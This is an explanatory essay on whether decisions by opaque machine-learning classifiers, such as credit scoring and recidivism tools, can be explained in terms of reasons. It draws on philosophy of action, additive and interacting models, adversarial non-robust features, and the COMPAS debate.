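# Can a decision by an opaque learned classifier be explained in terms of reasons?

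## What is being asked when we ask for a classifier's reasons?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks, scans into healthy and suspect ones, or emails into wanted mail and spam. Engineers once wrote the sorting rules by hand, but now they more often use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from many past cases. In deep learning, which most recent systems use, the rule is a network of numbers so large that nobody can follow how a given input led to a given output. Banks, hospitals and courts use such programs, and the people affected ask why a program decided as it did. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about what would count as an answer.

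*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) uses an invented case. Lucie applies online for a mortgage, giving the bank her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank turns her down. No person has looked at the application. A neural network named SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550 out of 1,000, which the bank considers very poor. Later in the book, SmartCredit's verdict is simply that Lucie is high risk.

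The bank can give Lucie a good reason for refusing her the mortgage. Her score was too low, and with a high enough score she would have had it. A consideration like that, without which the outcome would have been different, is a *decisive reason*. The difficulty arises when Lucie asks why she scored 550. The reason might be her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections between them. It also shows her her own file, a list of some 100,000 numbers, and lets her watch the calculation run. Its staff can point to the entry for her income, but they cannot tell her what difference that entry made.

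### Causes, considerations and justifications

When Lucie asks "why?", she may be asking what caused her score, whether in the machine, its history or her file. She may be asking what consideration the system acted on, as a human loan officer might act on a string of missed payments. Or she may want a justification, something that makes it right to rate her this way. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, thinks that people who ask why a bank rejected them mostly want a justification, and that the whole worry about opaque systems comes from the human practice of justifying decisions to one another. A full causal explanation might not resolve that worry. If Lucie learned that French film had lowered her score by 200 points, she would know the cause but still have a grievance about being rated that way.

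Even a request for causes can be answered in several ways. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, describes Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm recommends rejecting. An answer might cite the training data, the learning procedure, the way the algorithm computes, the choice of measurements used to represent Nora, or the particular features of hers on which the outcome depended. These answers can all be true, and which one counts as "the reason" depends on what the questioner already knows. Alvarez (2009) makes this point in *How many kinds of reasons?* with the example of her tulips, which died because the spring was unusually cold and also because she failed to bring them in.

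Alvarez also gives an example that distinguishes the kinds of reason. Jess is having an operation tomorrow, and a nurse tells her that she ought to fast. The fact that she is having the operation counts in favour of fasting, which makes it a *normative reason*. Jess goes without dinner in light of that fact, so it is also her *motivating reason*. When she declines a friend's invitation to go out, the same fact explains to him why she isn't eating, so it is also an *explanatory reason*.

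Here one fact counts in favour of fasting, is what Jess acts on, and explains why she fasts, but a single fact need not fill all three roles. Suppose the hospital has postponed the operation and nobody has told Jess. No operation tomorrow counts in favour of fasting. She still fasts in the light of the operation she expects, and what explains her fasting is a fact about her, that she believes the operation is tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same distinctions using Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. It also distinguishes a motive, such as Othello's jealousy, from his motivating reason. A *motive* is a standing aim or concern that makes certain considerations move an agent. Jealousy makes the supposed infidelity matter to Othello, but he does not reason from the premise that he is jealous.

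Explanatory reasons are easy to find, even for machines. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons *why* someone does a thing from the reasons *for which* they do it. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not a consideration he acted on, since he was asleep. It could become one if he overslept constantly and saw his doctor about it. Sandis observes that robots certainly have reasons why they behave as they do. Their programming is the structuring cause, which disposes them to respond in a certain way, and their surroundings provide the triggering cause, which prompts the response. For SmartCredit, the structuring cause is its trained network and the triggering cause is Lucie's file. We can say this without crediting the network with a point of view. On Alvarez's account, a rise in pressure is likewise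 a reason why an explosion occurred, though the explosion had no reason of its own for occurring.

It is still disputed whether SmartCredit rated Lucie *in the light of* anything, and whether what it relied on was a good basis for the rating. Most philosophers of action hold that what moves people is typically a fact, or supposed fact, about the world. The main alternative is that motivating reasons are mental states, which would rule out SmartCredit if programs have none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that view was dominant for decades and is now a minority position. On the majority view, Lucie's late payments, which are in her file, are the right sort of thing to be a reason. This is not enough to show that SmartCredit rated her for that reason, because most accounts also require the agent to believe or know the fact, so the difficulty lies in the relation between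 the network and the payments.

Cappelen and Dever give the deflationary reply to a character named Alfred, who builds such systems for a living. Alfred thinks it is loose talk to describe SmartCredit as "saying" anything about Lucie. The program is a sophisticated tool that produces a number, and the bank heeds the number because the tool is reliable. On this view, if there are any reasons, they are the bank's. When his philosophical opponent asks where the meaning of such a program's printout comes from, Alfred answers that it comes from the programmer, who chose the words. His opponent then imagines a perverse programmer who takes a program for spotting malignant moles and makes it print "guilty of second degree murder" instead of a probability of cancer. Alfred denies that this would turn it into legal software, because its whole training history made it a medical detector. He thereby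 concedes that what the output is about depends on how people trained the system, not on the words it prints.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

Training starts from past cases that someone has already labelled with the right answer. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, writes the collection as D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, where each xᵢ is a list of numbers describing one case and yᵢ is its label. For SmartCredit, x is a person's financial, demographic and social media record, and y is the credit score a human assessor gave that person.

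The engineers set up a network of simple units in layers, joined by connections that each carry a number called a weight. The weights start with no useful values. The program feeds in a case, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last layer produces a score. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between this score and the label into a single number for the error. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and the program shifts each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this cycle over a huge number of cases until the errors are acceptably small.

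SmartCredit scores Lucie using the same calculations, but without the correction. It takes her record as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through successive layers, and outputs a number. Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and in a later version of the example SmartCredit gives Lucie a probability of 0.8 for high risk and 0.2 for low risk. The bank still needs its own rule, such as a cut-off, to turn that output into a refusal.

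No one ever wrote down how much French film should count. Those entries affect the score only through the weights, which were adjusted in training to reduce the errors. The engineers did choose the labels, and that choice affects what the score could justify. If they train the network on assessors' old scores, it learns to reproduce the assessors' judgements, including their prejudices. If they train it on records of who later defaulted, as in another case Cappelen and Dever consider, it learns to estimate default. The screen might show "high risk" either way, but only the second system has had its errors measured against what borrowers did.

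### What kind of opacity this is

Lucie's case is instructive because her bank hid nothing from her. In practice, secrecy is often the first obstacle. Kasirzadeh notes that intellectual property rights and trade secrets keep outsiders from seeing the workings of many commercial systems. Müller uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where the institution could find out why its system produced a result but doesn't tell the person concerned, so disclosure is enough to remove it.

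A classifier can be opaque to experts as well as to people like Lucie, who never studied computer science. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network *inference-opaque* when expert humans cannot, on inspecting it, say why in general it gives output y for input x. Müller's "standard" or black-box opacity also affects analysts as well as the public, and he adds a "deep" grade for cases where no expert could remove the opacity even with the best efforts. In this report, a trained classifier is *opaque* when people cannot follow its path from input to output even when they can see all of its numbers.

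Zerilli distinguishes three grades of access to a system's workings. A system is *tractable* if it consists of definite, computable operations, so that anyone with enough patience or a second computer can reproduce its output exactly. It is *intelligible* if a trained person can inspect each piece and see what it contributes. It is *fathomable* if a person can take in the whole at once and could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A simple linear regression, which multiplies a handful of inputs by fixed coefficients and adds up the results, has all three properties. A long list of rules, or a random forest (which combines the outputs of many small decision trees), is too big to be fathomable but is still intelligible.

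All technical systems are tractable, including deep networks, which consist only of arithmetic. A deep network is not fathomable because it is too large. On Zerilli's account, it is not intelligible because the relationships it models are nonlinear and its inputs interact. In a linear model, one more late payment changes the score by the same amount for every applicant, so we can read off its coefficient and understand it on its own. In a deep network, the effect of a late payment may depend on age, income and many other inputs, whose effects may also depend on one another. Zerilli puts humans in the same row of his scheme as deep networks, which will matter when we consider how much to demand of either.

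Søgaard disagrees about what makes a model opaque. His test is to take a model that everyone finds transparent, add one suspect property, and see whether it becomes opaque. Nonlinearity alone doesn't have this effect, since a small decision tree is nonlinear and anyone can read it. Søgaard argues that size does. A naive Bayes classifier treats every input as separate evidence, so each parameter makes sense in isolation. But if it has a million parameters, no expert can say why it reached a verdict, because the inputs that counted may far outnumber what anybody can hold in mind. Zerilli would presumably still call such a model intelligible, since each part can be inspected. His standard is whether we can understand the parts, while Søgaard's is whether an expert can say why the model reached its verdict. Søgaard's example is awkward for anyone who takes an expert's inability to explain a result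 as proof that nothing in the system counted for or against it, because everything that counted in the giant naive Bayes model is open to inspection and the expert fails only because there is too much of it.

A network can also be what Søgaard calls *training-opaque*, meaning that experts cannot say how its weights came out of its training data. In his example, a doctor might support a cancer diagnosis by saying that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour, or that the patient's symptoms are identical to those of earlier patients who had cancer. Explanations that cite earlier cases are hard to give reliably for a network, because if two copies start out identical and are trained on the same cases in a different order, their predictions will depend on different cases.

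### Three ways to treat a machine

Programs could be hard to follow even before deep learning. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the *physical stance* works out the computer's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. This would be hopeless for a whole game, but it is the right stance when the computer doesn't respond because it is unplugged.

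In the *design stance*, we ignore the physics and predict the program's move from what the program and its parts are for, assuming that they all work as intended. Such a prediction fails if something breaks.

The *intentional stance* also assumes that the design is a good one. The computer's opponent works out the most rational move, given the aim of winning, the rules of chess and the computer's information about the board, and expects that move. This treats the computer as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires serves to explain and predict the behaviour, and he thought it made no difference to the calculation whether one called them beliefs or used a more cautious term. People can switch stances to suit their purpose. The player takes the intentional stance, the redesigner the design stance and the repairman the physical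 stance.

Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance. Those designers had written the programs themselves, whereas SmartCredit's builders wrote a training procedure that produced its weights. Explaining such a system as its builders do therefore means citing its training data, labels and loss function along with its parts and intended use. We can call this builders' version of the design stance the *engineering stance*, though the phrase is not Dennett's. From the engineering stance, SmartCredit gave Lucie a score of 550 because engineers fitted it to millions of old assessments, and the resulting weights produce that score from her record. From the intentional stance, we would say that it believed she had missed payments and was trying to score her accurately. Zerilli argues that intentional explanations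 are often enough for judging whether a decision was justified.

### The argument from silence

When Lucie presses the bank, she gets two different replies. At first the bank insists that her question has no real answer, since no single point in the network means anything and only the whole assesses her. Later it pleads that the calculation is too long and complicated for any human to understand. If the first reply is right, there is nothing to report. The second is compatible with there being a great deal to report, for instance thousands of *weak signals*, each of which shifts the output only slightly on its own. It is easy to slide from one reply to the other, and the slide yields an argument:

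1. If a system classified someone for reasons, then a person with full access to it could state a decisive reason for the result.
2. For the output of an opaque classifier, nobody can state a decisive reason, not even the engineers who built it.
3. So the opaque classifier had no reasons, and nobody should attribute any to it.

The second premise is an engineering claim and often looks true. The first is much more doubtful. It excludes *contributory reasons*, which count for an output without settling it, and it assumes that there were no reasons beyond those people can state. The conclusion cannot be about explanatory reasons, since even an explosion has those. It might be true of motivating reasons if no arrangement of weights ever amounts to taking something as a point against Lucie, but then opacity would be irrelevant. A one-line program that refuses everybody below a certain income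 has a decisive input that any clerk could state, and it would have no more reasons of its own than SmartCredit.

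## Why can engineers often find no decisive reason for an output?

The argument from silence assumes that nobody can state a decisive reason for an opaque classifier's output. This can happen even with a model simple enough to check by hand, though people usually blame the size of the network.

### Adding up evidence

A lender wants to know how probable it is that an applicant will default (call this D), given pieces of evidence e₁ to eₙ from her file. The calculation is easy if the pieces are independent, which here means that among people who go on to default, one piece is no help in predicting another, and that the same holds among people who repay. Under Bayes' rule, the lender starts from the odds of default before anyone opens the file. She multiplies them by one ratio for each piece of evidence: how common that piece is among defaulters, divided by how common it is among people who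 repay. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log [P(D | e₁, …, eₙ) / P(not D | e₁, …, eₙ)] = log [P(D) / P(not D)] + Σ log [P(eᵢ | D) / P(eᵢ | not D)]

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of default, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance of default, and log-odds of s mean a default probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

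An invented credit model that works this way has 200 weak signals. Each adds 0.1 to the log-odds of default if it points towards default and subtracts 0.1 if it points towards repayment. A signal that adds 0.1 is only about 10% more common among defaulters than among people who repay. The model also has a bankruptcy flag, which adds 3.0 if the applicant has been bankrupt and 0 otherwise. Adding 3.0 means that a past bankruptcy is about twenty times as common among defaulters. The score starts at 0, which represents even odds, and the bank refuses everyone whose final score is above 0.

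| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy flag | absent (0) | present (+3.0) |
| Signals against her | 115 (+11.5) | 100 (+10.0) |
| Signals for her | 85 (−8.5) | 100 (−10.0) |
| Score | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Probability of default | about 95% | about 95% |
| Lowest score after removing one entry | 2.9 (refused) | 0 (accepted) |

The bank refuses both women, with the same score. In B's case the bankruptcy is a decisive reason, because without it her signals cancel out and the bank accepts her. A's file has no such entry. Removing any one of the 115 signals against her lowers the probability of default only from about 95.3% to about 94.8%, and the bank would accept her only if thirty of them were removed. An engineer can print out every signal in her file with its exact weight, and an explanation method that ranks inputs by influence will return a long list of signals with similar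 influence, but neither will reveal a decisive reason because no single entry made the difference.

Whether a signal is decisive also depends on how far the total score is from the cut-off. Suppose a third applicant has no bankruptcy and one signal missing from her file, and of the rest, 100 count against her and 99 count for her. Her score is 0.1. Removing any one of the 100 would bring it down to 0 and get her the loan, so each of them is a decisive reason for the refusal, even though each weighs the same as the signals that were not decisive for A.

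Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found something similar in a real system, RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They used records of past releases to build 78 simple additive models that were about equally accurate. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a random inmate 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of inmates. Most disagreements involved inmates close to the cut-off. But even models that gave the same prediction weighted the factors very differently. For an inmate far from the cut-off, the choice of model hardly affected the prediction, but it did change which factors counted against him. Earlier work on American data, including *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), often found more conflict between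 equally accurate models. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agree more partly because the models had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising an inmate's risk for progress in rehabilitation.

The log-odds formula also assumes that the signals are independent, which is rarely true in real files. A woman who loses her job may miss three payments, overdraw her account and move somewhere cheaper, and a model that treats these as separate signals counts the job loss several times. If a job loss produced thirty of the signals against A, the bank would have accepted her without it, so a fact outside the file would have been decisive even though no entry in the file was. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, describe the links between a network's inputs in an explicit causal model, then search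 for the input values that caused a given output. In their case study, ignoring those links inflated the number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the causes reported that way were spurious by the standard of the causal model. Their search is exact and handled causal models of up to 28 variables within three minutes per case, but Lucie's file has some 100,000 entries.

### When the weight of a signal depends on the others

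In an additive model, each of A's 115 signals has a fixed share in the result. In a deep network, the shares may not be fixed. Suppose (this example is also invented) that a recent house move or a new job alone adds 0.1 to an applicant's score, but the two together subtract 0.1, because people who move to take up a job tend to repay. If an applicant has only moved, the move counts against her. If she has done both, deleting the move would raise her score by 0.2, so the move counts in her favour. Deleting the new job instead would also raise it by 0.2. Adding the two effects would give a reduction of 0.4, but the pair lowered her score by only 0.1, and there is no single correct way to divide that 0.1 between them.

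This is an *interaction*. We could write interactions into the credit model by adding a term for each combination of signals:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

Here b is a constant, each x is a signal and each w is a weight. With 200 signals there are 19,900 possible pairs and 1,313,400 possible triples. Deep networks aren't normally written out in this form, but their layers produce the same kind of dependence. In a *hidden layer*, which lies between input and output, a unit typically passes on its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the rest of the applicant's record keeps the sum below 0, a small change to a late-payment entry has no effect through that unit. An engineer can calculate the entry's influence exactly for Lucie, but only for small changes to her file. Deleting the entry may switch other units on or off, and then the calculation no longer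 holds.

The last step in such a network is usually still an addition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write a two-way classifier as

C(x) = sign(b + Σ w_f · f(x))

where each *feature* f is some function that turns the whole input into a number, and w_f is the weight on it. In a deep network the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. On that level the network resembles the invented credit model, with fixed weights and a sum. But each feature may mix thousands of entries from the file. An engineer looking for reasons therefore has two lists to choose from. The entries in the file have plain meanings but no fixed weights, and the features have fixed weights but often no plain meaning, although researchers have found single units that respond to recognisable things such as faces.

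The second list also changes if the engineers train the network again. According to Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, training is sensitive to both a network's initial weights and its training data. Small initial differences can grow into large ones, so two networks that do the same job equally well may learn different features. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because engineers could not remove this sensitivity without changing how such systems learn.

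A 1996 experiment also raises a doubt about the first list. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* recounts how Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart. After thousands of rounds of trial and rearrangement, the circuit did so almost perfectly. Several components were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit did not work without them. Thompson worked out that they were affecting their neighbours through slight electromagnetic interference. A list of inputs made from the wiring diagram would have omitted this interference. The circuit failed when he copied the layout to another batch of components or changed the temperature. A software classifier does not have quite this problem, because its input is a definite list of numbers. But its designers do not choose what it extracts from those numbers, just as Thompson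 did not choose the interference.

### Marr's two types of theory

The vision researcher David Marr considered systems of this sort in *Artificial Intelligence* (1977), where he distinguished two kinds of solution to an information-processing problem. A *Type 1* theory states what is being computed and why, separately from any program that does it. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. Mathematicians can understand the transform without reference to a particular algorithm, and engineers can choose among several algorithms to compute it. A problem has only a *Type 2* theory when many processes acting at once solve it and, in Marr's phrase, their "interaction is its own simplest description", so any shorter account would leave out something that matters.

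Marr's candidate for a Type 2 problem was predicting how a protein folds. Many forces act on the chain as it moves. Only a few of them matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some of the forces, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at one stage or another. The most promising work of the time simulated the whole process until the chain settled. Zerilli applies the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 theories to neural networks. We can describe a network exactly by its weights and equations, which is a Type 2 account, but we cannot readily break its task down into parts in the way a Type 1 theory requires.

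Lacking a Type 1 theory is different from lacking a decisive reason, though. The invented credit model has an excellent Type 1 theory, which is to add up independent evidence, yet no single signal was decisive in A's refusal. Protein folding, on Marr's account, has no such theory but has many decisive interactions. An engineer who cannot explain an output may therefore be facing a sum of many small parts, complex interactions, or both. In the first case, she understands the system completely. In the second, she may know that removing a particular entry would reverse the output without knowing why.

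Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there is none, and that a large, clumsy program can hide the few important decisions among many minor ones. He thought of the two types as the ends of a spectrum. He also warned against the opposite error of mistaking a predictive rule for an explanation. His example was Bela Julesz's rule about which visual textures people can tell apart, which was short and usually right, though Julesz himself found exceptions. Marr pointed out that the true explanation of how people distinguish textures might be quite different in nature from a rule that predicts their performance very well. The same caution applies to any short rule that predicts what a classifier will do.

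### Features that people cannot see

Engineers can also fail to find a decisive reason for an image classifier's output. Since the early 2010s researchers have known about *adversarial examples*, images that a classifier gets wrong after someone alters them too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers get these images wrong because they use real patterns in the data that people cannot perceive, and not because of glitches, as many had thought.

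Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1. They call a feature f *useful* if it correlates positively with the correct label, meaning E[y · f(x)] is above 0. It is *robust* if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to the input, meaning E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] is also above 0. A useful feature that fails the second test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

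To test whether such features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues took a set of labelled photographs and picked a wrong class at random for each one. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, then changed its label to match. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9% of the time on a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection. Classifiers trained on the unaltered pictures scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

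Traces of visible features could have leaked into the new labels, so in a second version the researchers chose the wrong class by a fixed rule. For instance, they labelled every dog as a cat, so that anything a network learned from the visible features would mislead it in the test. Accuracy fell to 43.7% and 64.4%, still far better than guessing among ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such features, nobody can expect explanations of them to be both meaningful to humans and faithful to what produced the output.

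Later work qualified this. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether non-robust features are real aspects of the world that human perception is too coarse to detect, and whether we would use them to classify things ourselves if we could recognise them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that some of them are entangled with recognisable features, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that non-robust features lose much of their value under other methods of training, which makes them look more like shortcuts than general facts about the pictures. None of this gives an engineer a decisive reason to point to in the image, because a feature that people cannot see is equally hard to cite whether it is a shortcut or a deep fact.

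Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, they repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of images. A network that could learn only from non-robust features reached 81.62% accuracy on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%, and 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. They also trained networks to resist adversarial changes, which pushes them towards features that people can recognise. On the tissue slides, this training reduced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the researchers degraded the slides, for example with blur or noise, the resistant network did much better than the ordinary one, at 45.78% against 24.89%. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a classifier that is more accurate on familiar images and one whose grounds a radiologist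 could recognise. All the networks were of one kind, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the size of the effect at clinical resolution is unknown.

This only partly supports the picture of thousands of weak signals, because a feature that people cannot see might still be a strong one, and a network might rely on just a few of them. The adversarial changes are better evidence. In the medical experiments, no pixel could change by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255, yet changes of this size reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks to almost zero. It is unlikely that any single pixel did that. More probably, a great many tiny changes pushed the output in the same direction and together reversed it.

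### How many inputs does an output depend on?

One strict method is to look for a *sufficient explanation*, a set of inputs that, when held at their actual values, keep the output the same however the other inputs vary, often within some small range. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes between a set that would lose this guarantee if we removed any input and the smallest set that provides it. In A's case, if the other inputs may take any value, guaranteeing a refusal requires 101 of the 115 signals against her. Any 101 will do, and there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to choose them. For B, every sufficient set includes the bankruptcy flag, but the smallest also contains 86 signals, so even a decisive reason may not be sufficient by itself.

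The usual procedure starts with all the inputs and drops them one at a time, as long as a checking program can still certify the output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out that the remaining set can depend strongly on the order of dropping. Two auditors who went through A's file in different orders could produce correct lists that differ in as many as 14 entries. For neural networks, the search also takes a lot of computation. In one version of the problem, the task is to decide whether k inputs or fewer are enough to keep the output when fixed stand-in values replace all the rest. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this version is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

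Some networks do depend mainly on a few inputs. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes a case from the mathematics of knots, in which researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its algebraic "signature", from a range of geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The researchers then measured how sensitive its error was to each measurement and found that three of them were responsible for most of its success. This helped the mathematicians form a conjecture of their own. Nautilus reports a simpler example, in which researchers tested a network on whether a room in a picture had drapes and tracked which parts of the picture it processed. It started at the bottom of the image and stopped if it detected a bed there, apparently because windows with drapes tended to be in bedrooms in the training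 pictures. An engineer could easily state the bed as the reason for the network's answer, though it is a poor reason to conclude that a room has drapes.

The best-known evidence that a few features can be enough concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS, "with its 137 features", to a simple linear formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and found the two about equally accurate. Singh and Castillo found something similar in Catalonia. Simple scoring models built from the 43 features of the tool used there did as well on later releases as a far more complex method that combines many decision trees.

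COMPAS is an awkward example of an opaque classifier, however, because it is chiefly secrecy that keeps outsiders from following it. Its vendor, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, likewise note in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable factors COMPAS collects, such as employment or drug use, contribute to the overall score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the documented formula for the violence score. It has five terms: the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and three subscales for violence, education and work, and past non-compliance. The subscales draw on 26 questionnaire items between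 them, so the score has five inputs if one counts each subscale as one input, or 28 if one counts the items separately.

More importantly, two equally accurate classifiers can give different outputs. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 65% of the time could disagree about as many as 70% of cases, if they never made the same mistake. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) gives figures from another part of Dressel and Farid's study, in which people recruited online read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants. Their pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet the crowd and COMPAS agreed about only 69.2% of the defendants and made opposite predictions about the other 308. If one of those 308 asked why COMPAS had rated him a high risk, the crowd's reasons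 for predicting the opposite would not explain the rating. The two-feature formula would not explain it either, because it shows only that very little information is needed to predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does, not which information COMPAS relied on in his case.

A simple model fitted to COMPAS scores, rather than to what defendants later did, may reproduce many of the scores correctly while misstating how much a defendant's age affected them. Rudin and colleagues explain that outsiders who tried this lacked many of the questionnaire answers. If those answers vary with age, the model compensates for the missing ones by giving age a different weight from the one it has in COMPAS.

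## If no signal was decisive, were there still reasons?

The bank refused applicant A even though no single entry in her file made the difference. Someone who doubts that classifiers have reasons can start from that fact and give a longer version of the argument from silence:

1. No single consideration was decisive for this output.
2. If no single consideration was decisive, nobody can state the reasons for the output.
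3. If nobody can state the reasons for an output, there were none.
4. So there were no reasons for this output.

The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* comes close to this reasoning. It discusses a deep-learning system that reads mammograms about as well as pairs of trained diagnosticians. Because nobody can readily explain the patterns the system relies on, the article concludes that "the AI doesn't provide reasons for its conclusions", and that the experts who rely on it can't either. It is easy to move from the claim that a system provides no reasons to the different claim that it has none.

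The argument conflates three claims: that no reason was decisive, that nobody can state the reasons, and that there were none. The third trivially implies the first two, but neither of those implies the other or the third. A's refusal had no decisive reason, yet an engineer can state everything that counted. A scan classifier might flag an image because of one faint texture that no human eye can pick out, in which case the reason is decisive but nobody can state it. A lender would have no reasons concerning its borrowers only if it picked them by lottery.

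Premise 1 is true of A but false of B, whose bankruptcy was decisive. The model scored both women by the same kind of sum and gave them the same score, so it would be strange if there were reasons for refusing B and none for refusing A. Requiring reasons to be decisive gives an even stranger result for the applicant who scored only 0.1, because the case against her was much weaker but included a hundred decisive reasons. Decisiveness is therefore a poor test of whether a signal counted.

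Premise 2 is false, because the engineer can print A's 200 signals with their weights. The list is long and A may find it useless, but it contains all the reasons. Deep networks are harder to explain, since their signals interact and their internal features often have no names. But these obstacles are separate from the lack of a decisive signal, and can remain even when there is one.

Premise 3 is an inference from whether people can state reasons to whether there were any. But a judge who decides a case and dies before explaining it still had reasons, even though nobody can state them. A sceptic could reply that her reasons were only out of reach, whereas engineers have full access to the classifier. But full access isn't always enough, as Søgaard's example of a naive Bayes model with a million parameters shows.

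The refusal might stand if we removed any one signal but not if we removed them all. We therefore can't skip premises 2 and 3 and conclude that no signal counted just because no single one made a difference. That reasoning would also imply that no votes helped pass a motion that won by 115 to 85, because no single supporter was decisive. But if thirty supporters had stayed at home, the vote would have been tied.

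### Reasons that count without settling the matter

Moral philosophers have terms for considerations like A's signals. W. D. Ross called a duty *prima facie* if it really bears on what to do but may give way to a more important one. Jonathan Dancy calls such reasons "contributory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. The encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs her reason to stay at home. She still has that reason, and it might outweigh the promise if she were exhausted.

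The 85 signals in A's favour are outweighed in the same way. They lowered her estimated probability of default from more than 99.99% (a score of 11.5) to about 95%, but she would have been refused either way.

Several reasons can also outweigh an opposing reason together when none of them would alone. Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, imagines a bridge with a $25 toll, with a cinema and a restaurant on the other side. Neither the film nor the meal is worth the toll by itself, but the two together are. Reasons for belief can combine in the same way. In another of Nair's examples, a friend remembers reading in a textbook that a certain bird has black feathers, while the narrator remembers learning from a documentary and a travel guide that they are white. The textbook may be better evidence than either of the other sources but weaker evidence than the two combined.

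Larger cases are common in skilled work. A historian, for example, might date an unsigned letter to the 1790s from a dozen details that are each weak evidence. The paper is of a kind slightly more common before 1800 than after. The writer spells "public" with a k, though some people went on doing so for decades. The greeting is a little old-fashioned, and the price given for candles is a little low. One phrase counts against the date because dictionaries first record it in 1805, though dictionaries often miss early uses. If any one detail were missing, the historian would still give the same date. If a colleague asked for *the* reason, she would have to say that it was everything together, and the colleague would be wrong to conclude that she had no reason.

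Reasons don't always add up like this. Nair points out that if the film and the only sitting at the restaurant are at the same time, the two together are no better a reason to cross the bridge than one of them. For some runners, heat and rain are each a reason to stay in, but the rain makes the heat easier to bear, so together they are a weaker reason. The fact that an act would cause pain and the fact that it would cause severe pain are both reasons against it, but adding them would count the same pain twice. A credit model double-counts in the same way when it treats the missed payments and the overdraft that followed one job loss as separate evidence.

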